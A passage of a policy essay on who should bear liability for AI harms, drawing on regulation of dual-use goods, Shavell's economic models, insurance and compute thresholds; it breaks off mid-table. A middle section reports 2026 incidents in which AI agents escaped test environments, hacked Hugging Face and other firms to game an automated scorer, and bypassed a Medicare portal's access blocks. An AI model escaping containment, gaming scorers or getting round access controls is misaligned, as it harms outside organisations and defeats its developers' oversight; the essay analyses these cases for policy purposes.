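Marcus objected that the law does not treat every dual-use product like a hammer. Explosives have many legitimate uses, but the law regulates how companies make and distribute them, who may buy them and what sellers must report. He also observed that SB 1047 required much less than the government approval process for new drugs. The table compares several goods.

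| Good | Control on the maker or seller | Why control at that point helps |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive precursors | The EU bars unlicensed members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set strengths, and sellers must report suspicious purchases | A small quantity can kill many people, and the seller deals with the buyer |
| Medicines | In the United States, a manufacturer must show that a new drug is safe and effective for a stated use | Patients cannot test a drug for themselves |
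| Aircraft | Regulators certify the design, and certify engines separately | One design fault can recur in every aircraft |
| Synthetic DNA | Many suppliers check the sequence and the customer, largely under guidance and industry practice | The order itself may reveal the danger |
| Electric motors | Efficiency standards, and ordinary liability for defects | An inefficient motor wastes power in any product |
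| Hammers | Ordinary liability for defects | The danger is obvious, and one hammer can do only limited harm |

Regulators control some products at source despite their many uses. Hydrogen peroxide bleaches hair and disinfects surfaces, but at high concentrations it is also an explosive precursor. Regulators examine medicines before sale, even though doctors may prescribe an approved medicine for purposes its manufacturer never tested. Aircraft engines are the hardest case for Ng's argument, because an engine is a component that others build into a finished product, and regulators still certify it. The United States and the EU also set efficiency standards for many electric motors, Ng's own example, because it is easier to deal with wasted power once, at the factory, than in every machine that contains a motor.

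Goods that are strictly controlled at source can do more damage than a hammer through a single misuse or defect, and the danger is harder for people downstream to see. The maker or seller can also do something useful about it. A hammer manufacturer has no practical way to tell a carpenter from an attacker, and the person holding the hammer knows exactly what it can do. A DNA supplier can compare an order with known dangerous sequences before shipping it.

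By these standards, a frontier model belongs in different groups depending on the harm. When someone misuses it to write phishing emails, it is much like the hammer, since one email does limited damage and the developer cannot easily recognise it as phishing. When someone uses it to help attack a power grid, it is closer to the explosive precursor, because the possible damage is large, the victims cannot inspect the model, and a developer that hosts it may notice a suspicious series of requests. A flaw that appears in training is more like a fault in an aircraft engine, because it can spread to every product built on the model.

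One difference still favours Ng. Governments introduced most of the strict controls after long experience of explosions, poisonings and crashes, and they can test chemicals and engines against fairly settled standards, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models are much newer. This is a reason to be careful about what a law on models requires, and perhaps to start with testing and reporting instead of approval, but it does not show that every duty belongs downstream.

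The comparison with physical goods doesn't fully support developers' critics either. Unlike a chemical, which is used up, a model's weights can be copied without limit by anyone who has them, so controls on AI models may be harder to maintain after a leak or an open release.

### The blender and the guided bomb

Ng's two applications of the motor call for very different kinds of law. A regulator can test a blender's blades and lid, and the manufacturer will probably comply because it wants to stay in business. Ng is right that the regulator could not tell whether the blender was safe by examining the motor alone. He gave similar examples of good AI regulation in TIME, citing a US Senate bill against sexual deepfakes made without consent and Federal Trade Commission guidance on fake product reviews. Both concern a recognisable kind of conduct with identifiable victims.

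Ng suggests that governments can deal with guided bombs by banning whole classes of applications, "like certain types of munitions". A ban on the finished weapon has little effect on someone who already intends to commit murder, so governments also restrict the parts that make the weapon dangerous, including military explosives and guidance systems. They do not restrict the motor, because motors are common and contribute little to the bomb's ability to find and destroy a target.

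The comparison does not settle which part of the bomb an AI model resembles. If an extremist uses a chatbot to fix the spelling in a manifesto, the model is as incidental as the motor. Its role is closer to the guidance system's when an agent finds a weakness in a hospital's network and carries out the attack by itself.

The answer depends on a model's capabilities and on what people could do without it, so it could change from one model to the next, whereas the function of an electric motor stays much the same. Ng's distinction works best for businesses that sell products openly. Most of SB 1047's critical harms involved uses more like the bomb in his example than like those products.

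### Harm without a downstream user

The discussion so far concerns people who obtain a model and misuse it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many proposed policies did not address the difficulties of creating powerful AI safely. In 2026, several companies discovered that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computers during tests or internal research, when no customer was involved.

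The largest known case began with a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released, and on an internal research prototype. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to examine the events, found about 1,200 agents communicating through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

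Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July and went public a day later. The attack harmed Hugging Face, which had to investigate and repair its systems, and some of its customers. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, notes that Hugging Face confirmed access to five customer datasets.

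OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests on 23 July. The company suspended all cyber evaluations that day and had identified three affected organisations by 24 July. It notified them and its outside testing partner on 27 July, although it had trouble reaching one organisation, and published its findings on 30 July (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The models had been told in their test instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an environment run by an outside company was misconfigured.

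In the most serious of these incidents, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that reached 15 outside systems within an hour. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic acknowledged that others had contributed to the error, but said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

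In a related incident in August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Someone other than the developer was using the model, but that user was a government tester trying to assess the danger.

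In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine, not taking a hacking test, when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information on 18 June US time. The agent got around the restrictions and obtained non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

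Marles also described the agent's contact with other Australian government sites as entirely normal, but documents the government released in November complicate this account. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs, but did not notify the Australian government agency that runs the portal until 10 September. It wrote to a public mailbox for security tips, where agency staff found the message the following afternoon. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the total delay at 84 days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised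 OpenAI for the delay and said the investigation would look at why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

None of the known damage approached the scale of SB 1047's critical harms, but the incidents are hard to reconcile with the argument that harm arises when customers apply a model. The affected organisations had no contract with the developer for the test and no warning of it. Except for Hugging Face, they mostly depended on the developer to tell them that anything had happened.

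Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context holds up better than Ng's comparison with motors. The same models might have behaved acceptably with classifiers switched on or in a properly isolated environment, so safety did depend partly on the setting. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the training of models to behave as intended, as of security. But the developers chose the setting, or the contractor that provided it. If safety depends on context and the developer controls the context, the duty naturally belongs with the developer.

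In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that testers find out what attackers could do with the latest models, to give others early warning. That is still a good reason to run such tests, but it now seems clear from these incidents that the tests need their own safety rules.

### Treating the laboratory as the user

Advocates of use-based rules can reply that a company testing its own model is the user, and that existing laws forbid breaking into other people's computers or carelessly harming others. On this view, the incidents are a reason to enforce those laws, and a special law on model development would add little.

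California law provides some support for this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September under the state's anti-hacking statute and AB 316. AB 316 prevents companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm on its own. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, rather than damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

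Intent may be a difficulty, because computer-crime laws generally require someone to have accessed a system knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its agents did. AB 316 removes one defence, but it does not make an accidental break-in deliberate. Federal law is also unsettled for AI agents. Mondaq's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI* discusses Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, which raises the question of who can authorise access when an agent acts for a user. In that dispute, a user had asked the agent to do something on Amazon's site, whereas nobody at OpenAI asked its agents to enter Hugging Face.

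A negligence claim would not require proof of intent, but the claimant would need to show that OpenAI's carelessness caused a loss the law recognises. The company's own technical report may help the claimant. According to Axios' summary in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of those signs could have led to an earlier response. A court would have to decide whether a careful company would have recognised the signs at the time.

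Public authorities have mostly used other laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

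The most important case so far is California attorney general Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. The second is that unsafe development and testing were a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta is asking for court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct.

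His complaint bears on whether the attack was foreseeable. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and reports his allegation that OpenAI had itself warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but the reply makes it harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

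The complaint also claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions. These are the company's own reports, and they are not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. SGGP, citing NBC News, reports a further allegation that OpenAI had made only 27 of them public. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. Much of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's report and a study by METR and Redwood Research that covered only 7 to 13 July.

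If the lawsuits succeed, they will support the claim that existing law can apply to a laboratory as the user of its own models, but they will also make it harder to argue that the law should leave development alone. The California Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which accused OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A judge who ordered OpenAI to correct this would be making a rule about how a company develops models, though only for one defendant and only after outsiders had been harmed.

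## The argument that harmful uses are already illegal

Fraud, hacking and murder are crimes whatever tool the offender uses. California is suing OpenAI under consumer protection and nuisance laws that predate frontier models. Many opponents of special rules for developers conclude that governments should enforce existing laws and add new ones only where evidence shows a gap. This approach is enough only if existing law covers AI-assisted harm, enforcement is strong enough to deter it, and legislators can fill any gap before the damage becomes too great.

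Perault adds that someone who uses AI to commit fraud is equally guilty whether or not the model's developer completed a safety assessment, so he thinks rules on developers do not directly protect consumers. His firm, a16z, later developed the argument in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, which compares regulating development to a bank shot in billiards. To reduce fraud, the firm would have the government prosecute fraudsters rather than require every toolmaker to assess how its product might help them.

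In the guide, a16z concedes that its approach works only if agencies have the money, staff and expertise to investigate. It expects weak enforcement to make regulating development more tempting, since checking a company's compliance is easier than prosecuting harmful conduct.

### What prosecutors, agencies and courts have done

Recent cases confirm that using AI is not in itself a defence, but their results have been mixed. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer sent New Hampshire voters phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. State prosecutors charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Part of his defence was unrelated to AI: he argued that the national Democratic Party had not recognised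 the primary.

Companies that use AI to make decisions have also faced claims under ordinary law. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that its automated lending decisions disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against older people. A federal judge in California let him sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its software, and in May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join. The claim resembles the earlier example of a hiring product that marks down older applicants, and it is against the software's supplier rather than an employer.

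A policy of relying on existing law depends heavily on who enforces it. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr, whose writing assistant could turn a short prompt into a detailed customer review, of giving people the means to deceive consumers. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under new leadership but the same statute, the commission set the order aside because it no longer thought its complaint had shown a violation.

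Families have brought some of the most important suits against developers. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product under product liability law. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the death at least partly on his misuse of ChatGPT.

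a16z worries that suits over users' conduct could impose massive penalties on the makers of general-purpose tools and leave only the richest companies in the market. But these suits also rely on existing law. Ball made the point in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*: tort law always applies in the background unless a statute displaces it, and no statute exempts software in general. He cited a case against Snap over a "speed filter", a feature that showed how fast a user was moving and that, according to the claims, led to serious car crashes. Anyone who wants the law to leave developers alone therefore has to change it in their favour.

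None of these cases involved a catastrophe. Most involved harm to individuals and a defendant whom the claimant or prosecutor could name. After-the-fact enforcement works best under those conditions.

### Whether a ban prevents an attack

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that outlawing bioweapon attacks does not prevent them. Simon Last, co-founder of the software company Notion, and Lekas wrote opposing articles about the bill for the Los Angeles Times. Last observed that cyberattacks and the use of bioweapons were already illegal, but argued that the law lacked a way to prevent the harm, such as the safety tests that makers of cars, aircraft and medicines must carry out.

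Paul Lekas, who works for a software trade association, wanted the law to target foreseeable harms and people who used AI maliciously. He compared SB 1047 to halting production of a prescription medicine because someone had taken it illegally or overdosed. The comparison supports Last's argument better, because medicines need approval before sale.

Last's reply needs some qualification, because criminal law does prevent some attacks. The threat of prison deters people, and police can arrest someone for an attempt or a conspiracy before anyone is hurt. In the United States, merely possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon is a crime. But these laws depend on police finding the plot in time or on the attacker fearing punishment. They offer much less protection against someone who expects to die in the attack or who works for a hostile government.

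a16z likens duties that apply before harm to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. A duty to test a model is closer to a building inspection. It requires a precaution from a company without accusing anyone of a future crime.

The number of offences can also overwhelm enforcement. Suppose the police needed ten hours to investigate each of the 10,000 daily frauds in Ball's hypothetical. One day's frauds would take 100,000 hours, or an eight-hour shift from each of 12,500 officers. Ball expects the police to learn to work on a larger scale, and AI might considerably reduce the time per case. Even so, a change to the model or its monitoring might prevent the next day's frauds with far less work.

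### When safety rules work better than liability

Legal economists have long studied the choice between penalizing harm after it occurs and setting rules to prevent it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice should depend on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

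An earlier paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how the first three work together. A company spends *x* on care, which reduces the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that faces only liability minimises a different sum:

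*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that a victim sues, *y* is the company's assets, and *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims might not sue, or the harm exceeds the assets, the company takes too little care. A regulator can require more care, but in the model it doesn't know how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous.

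The knowledge factor may favour opponents of safety rules, because a developer knows its training data, test results and customers far better than a government agency does, and a detailed rule could soon be out of date. In an extension of his model, Shavell considers a risk that the regulator understands better than the companies do. In AI, the regulator might have secret intelligence about a group trying to build a weapon. But the developer's better knowledge is a reason to make the developer liable, so that it has to act on what it knows. It doesn't support shifting liability to a user who knows even less about the AI model.

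Liability is a weaker deterrent when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant and spend too little on safety, because it can lose no more than it has. The largest AI developers could pay for harm at SB 1047's $500 million threshold, but a startup might not be able to, and no company could pay for a severe pandemic. Commentary published by LawAI, a research institute, adds that a catastrophe might disrupt society so badly that courts could no longer enforce an award.

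Victims can sue only if they know that they were harmed and by whom, and most victims in the Anthropic incidents did not know this at first. Victims of large-scale fraud may know about the loss but find it too small to justify a lawsuit. A major attack would bring a thorough investigation, but investigators would probably need records of the attacker's requests to prove that a particular model had helped. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records for copies that run on other people's computers.

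**Administrative cost** favours liability over regulation. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates why with restaurant sprinklers. A $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4 percent to 1 percent, preventing $3,000 of expected harm. Checking whether a restaurant has installed one costs $500. A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends that amount on each, while a court checks only after a fire. Since the threat of a lawsuit persuades restaurants to install sprinklers, the court's expected cost is 1 percent of $500, or $5 per restaurant.

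The saving matters less for frontier AI because there are few companies to inspect. The sprinkler result also assumes that restaurants can pay for the damage, and Shavell acknowledges that regulation may be better when they cannot or when causation is hard to prove.

For catastrophic harm, the developer's ability to pay seems the most important of the four factors. Better knowledge and cheaper enforcement matter little if the company would bear only a small fraction of the loss. Shavell similarly suggested in 1984 that ordinary accidents be left mainly to liability, but that activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment be regulated directly. In his 1983 model, combining liability and regulation is often best, because liability encourages the more dangerous companies to do more than the regulator requires, so the regulator can require less of everyone. But if companies could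 pay for very little of the harm, liability adds nothing to regulation.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Shavell's factors help decide between rules and liability, but they do not identify which company or person should be liable. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost.

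a16z accepts this principle, under the name "least cost avoider", and concedes that developers are better placed than users to change how a model works. Its objection is that many of those changes would be too broad. A developer that feared liability might refuse whole categories of requests or give vague answers, and millions of honest users would lose something useful. Calabresi's principle can take account of this, because the cost of a precaution includes the benefits people give up. The objection is strong against a model that refuses to write emails in case one is a phishing email. It has much less force against protecting a model's weights from theft, which takes nothing away from ordinary users.

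A contributor to *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes error from malice. Designing against error is often efficient because one design change can save many users from having to be constantly careful. Designing against malice is harder because attackers can adapt to safeguards, whereas refraining from malicious use takes almost no effort. The ease of refraining is a good reason to punish the attacker, but it does not help much in deciding who should prevent the attack, because someone who has already chosen to do harm will not refrain.

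Courts may also misidentify the cheapest avoider. Segal (2026) argues, with examples from medicine, self-driving cars and credit, that tort law concentrates on the discretion of people downstream and should give more weight to whoever controls the training data, model design and monitoring. In the earlier triage example, the cheapest avoider is probably the hospital if staff ignored a warning, and the developer if the fault arose in training. Neither can be sure in advance which of them a court would choose, so each may leave the precaution to the other.

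### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, misuse of a model has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The developer can halve that chance to 0.1 percent by spending $5 million a year on a precaution. Expected harm then falls from $20 million to $10 million a year, so society avoids $10 million of expected harm each year for $5 million.

If only the user is liable and has $1 million, the victims can recover at most one ten-thousandth of their loss. The developer would pay the whole cost of the precaution and gain nothing from it.

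Now suppose the developer is strictly liable, so it must pay whether or not it was careless, but has only $2 billion in assets. Its expected payment is $4 million a year without the precaution (0.2 percent of $2 billion) and $2 million with it. The precaution saves the developer $2 million and costs $5 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances will still skip it.

A negligence rule gives the developer a stronger incentive, as Shavell showed in general terms. If courts regard the precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing even if the harm occurs. This saves the developer the full $4 million, which is still too little to make the precaution worth taking.

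| Developer's position | Yearly saving from the $5 million precaution | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | No |
| Strict liability, $2 billion in assets | $2 million | No |
| Negligence, $2 billion in assets | $4 million | No |
| Strict liability, at least $10 billion in assets | $10 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, premium reflects the precaution | $10 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, premium ignores the precaution | $0 | No |

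The example assumes that victims always sue. If they sued only half the time, every saving that depends on liability would halve, and even a developer with $10 billion would only break even on the precaution. But the example also ignores the staff's consciences and damage to the company's reputation, both of which may lead developers to take more care.

The result also depends on the company's size. Under strict liability, the precaution becomes worthwhile once the developer has more than $5 billion to lose. Several frontier developers are worth far more than that, so liability might work well for them against harm of this size. For a harm of $1 trillion the problem would return, especially because a company's market value could collapse after the disaster, leaving less to compensate victims.

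### What insurance or a duty of care would change

A developer with $2 billion has little reason to buy $10 billion of insurance voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would cover losses it could never pay. The government could make insurance compulsory. If insurers charged a premium equal to the expected harm, the developer would pay $20 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it, so it would spend $5 million on the precaution to save $10 million.

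This works only if the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and, as Shavell warns, compulsory insurance may lead to less care than no insurance. An insurer could check fairly easily that a developer had installed a classifier, but would find it harder to judge whether staff took a worrying test result seriously.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI risks seen so far. For catastrophic losses, by contrast, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent and limits its argument to catastrophes that are still insurable. Geistfeld warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised the cost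 of insuring them by more than the extra safety was worth.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal for dealing with uninsurable harm. He would combine strict liability with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes.

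In the invented example, suppose the chance of such a near miss is 2 percent a year and the precaution cuts it to 1 percent. Punitive damages of $800 million for each near miss would make the precaution worth another $8 million to the developer. Added to the $2 million the developer already saves under strict liability, this equals the full $10 million benefit to society.

This use of punitive damages would be new and might face constitutional challenges. Courts would also have to estimate how close an accident came to catastrophe. Another LawAI article acknowledges that the method fails if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe.

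A statutory duty of care, which some later federal bills also propose, can avoid the problem of limited assets if the government can enforce it before anyone is hurt. If a regulator has a 50% chance each year of discovering that the developer has skipped the precaution, a fine of more than $10 million would make the precaution worthwhile, and a developer with $2 billion could pay it. But the regulator would have to know which precaution to require, which brings back the problem of knowledge.

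SB 1047 lost much of this advantage when the August amendments tied its civil penalties to actual or imminent harm. A first penalty of $10 million, multiplied by the 0.2 percent chance of harm in the example, adds only $20,000 a year to the expected cost of carelessness. The real incentive could have been larger, since penalties did not require a catastrophe. A contributor to Lawfare also valued the bill's duty because negligence makes a court examine what a system's builders did, whereas product liability focuses on the product's features.

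### Proposals to shield developers

a16z does not propose complete immunity. It would have courts presume that users are responsible for the outputs they request, unless the developer was clearly at fault, for example because it designed a product to break the law. The presumption would help developers to get weak cases dismissed early, before the expense of a trial. The firm also suggests that legislators consider a cap on damages and a deadline for claims that runs from a product's release. It would prefer attorneys general, rather than private claimants, to bring cases about AI development. Under that rule Bonta could still sue OpenAI, but LASST probably could not.

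Another of the firm's proposals would make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Victims would have to collect the rest from the user, who has $1 million in the invented example, though the rule seems fair to a startup that played a minor part in the harm. If a court assigned the developer 10 percent of the fault, the developer would owe $1 billion and the user would owe $9 billion. The precaution would then save the developer $1 million instead of $2 million. A damages cap of $100 million would reduce the saving to $100,000.

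One of a16z's ideas could improve safety. A developer that promptly reported a failure to a federal agency would receive legal protection for its report, as companies do for some reports of cyber incidents. The delays in 2026 are a good reason to make disclosure less risky, provided the protection covers the report and not the failure itself.

Ball's shield requires more of developers in return, because a private body must certify them. In the example, it could work better than liability alone. If the certifier required the $5 million precaution, the developer would take it, even though it could no longer be sued over customers' misuse. Victims would lose their claim to the developer's $2 billion, but the harm would be half as likely.

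The scheme is voluntary, however, and the developer with $2 billion might not join, because it would spend $5 million on the precaution to avoid an expected liability of $4 million. Protection from lawsuits over more common kinds of misuse, such as fraud, could make joining worthwhile. Shavell would also object to the scheme's legal protection. He argues that complying with a regulation should not protect a company from negligence claims, because a court that investigates one accident can examine details that no regulator could practically check at every company.

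## The argument that model rules catch the wrong developers

Someone must decide which developers a duty applies to, whether a court, a private certifier or a government agency enforces it. Opponents of SB 1047 and later bills say lawmakers have drawn this line badly. They argue that the amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of danger, that compliance costs favour large companies, and that developers of open-weight models cannot control what happens after release, so a duty to do so would discourage them from publishing. Better drafting could answer only some of these complaints.

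### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate the total in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about four quadrillion (4 × 10^15) operations a second, according to *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, an a16z conversation between Perault and Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the firm. Ten thousand of these chips at full speed would reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, though a real run would take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

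*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out the case for this measure. Among models of the same type, those trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The amount of computation is fairly easy to define and verify, and large training runs are so expensive that a high threshold exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators can track scarce chips and energy to see which companies are preparing large runs.

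Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research singles out 10^26 operations as the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and that most of SB 1047's supporters treated the number only as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. They do not object to rough proxies, which are common in law, but they question whether this one still works.

### Cheaper training and reasoning models

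The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, raised this concern while California was debating the bill. Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

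Her argument soon gained support from OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto. The model was trained to reason at length before answering. Its answers improve when it reasons for longer, and a threshold based on training does not count that extra computation. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They also ask whether dozens or hundreds of such models working together would be less dangerous than one large model.

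Developers have other ways to get capable models from less training. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Algorithms also improve, and Ball expected in 2025 that capabilities that were expensive then would cost about a tenth as much within 12 months. If training costs fell at that rate, a developer could match a $100 million model a year later for $10 million, well below SB 1047's cost threshold.

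The largest developers keep using more computation, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. The first model to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites projections by the research organisation Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore cover large models that are no longer near the frontier, and it can still miss a small model that is dangerous.

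Appenzeller calls any fixed compute threshold a "time bomb", because hobbyists will eventually be able to train a covered model at home. On his own figures, that is still many years away. A single H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. If chips became 1,000 times faster over the next decade, as he says they did over the last, one chip would still need more than nine months. The growing number of companies above the threshold is a more immediate problem.

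Counting the operations is also becoming harder. It is unclear whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed run. A startup that builds on someone else's open-weight model may not know how much computation went into the original. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could answer such questions differently, so that the law covered a model in one state but not in another. Lawmakers can write a rule for each of these cases, but they would have to revise the rules often.

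Ball also argues, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that thresholds give developers another reason to use less computation. For most developers this incentive is probably weak, since chips and electricity already cost far more than publishing a few documents. It could matter to a company just below a threshold if crossing it brought heavy duties.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observes that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most computation. The reasoning models weaken this claim as it applies to individual models, but it is more persuasive when applied to companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed whatever threshold lawmakers set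 now. A threshold may therefore identify the leading developers even if it misses some of their models.

### Small specialised models

Some evidence supports Newsom's worry about small, specialised models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them new molecules that might be deadlier than known agents. Someone would still have to make the molecules and find out whether they worked, but the experiment is a good reason to think that a model can be dangerous in a narrow field without being a very large general-purpose model.

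SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it would not cover such a system however much computation its training took.

Appenzeller goes further and doubts that anyone could name a threat for which large models are more dangerous than small specialised ones. The attack on Hugging Face seems to be such a threat, because escaping the test, coordinating as a group and breaking into an unfamiliar company's systems required a wide range of skills. A specialised model might be as good at one of these steps, but it would probably need other software or a person to do the rest.

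A lawmaker worried about both kinds of model could write a separate rule for systems that design molecules or pathogens. The danger of small models is a reason to add that rule, but it does not make large models safer or justify exempting their developers.

### Five ways to draw the line

After his veto, Newsom convened a working group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group produced (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), compared thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training (including computation), the model's capabilities and its effect on society. It recommended choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose, then asking when anyone can measure it, how reliably, and whether outsiders can check the result.

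The table applies these questions to five possible triggers. The dollar and computing figures come from actual bills and laws.

| Trigger | When the answer is known | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
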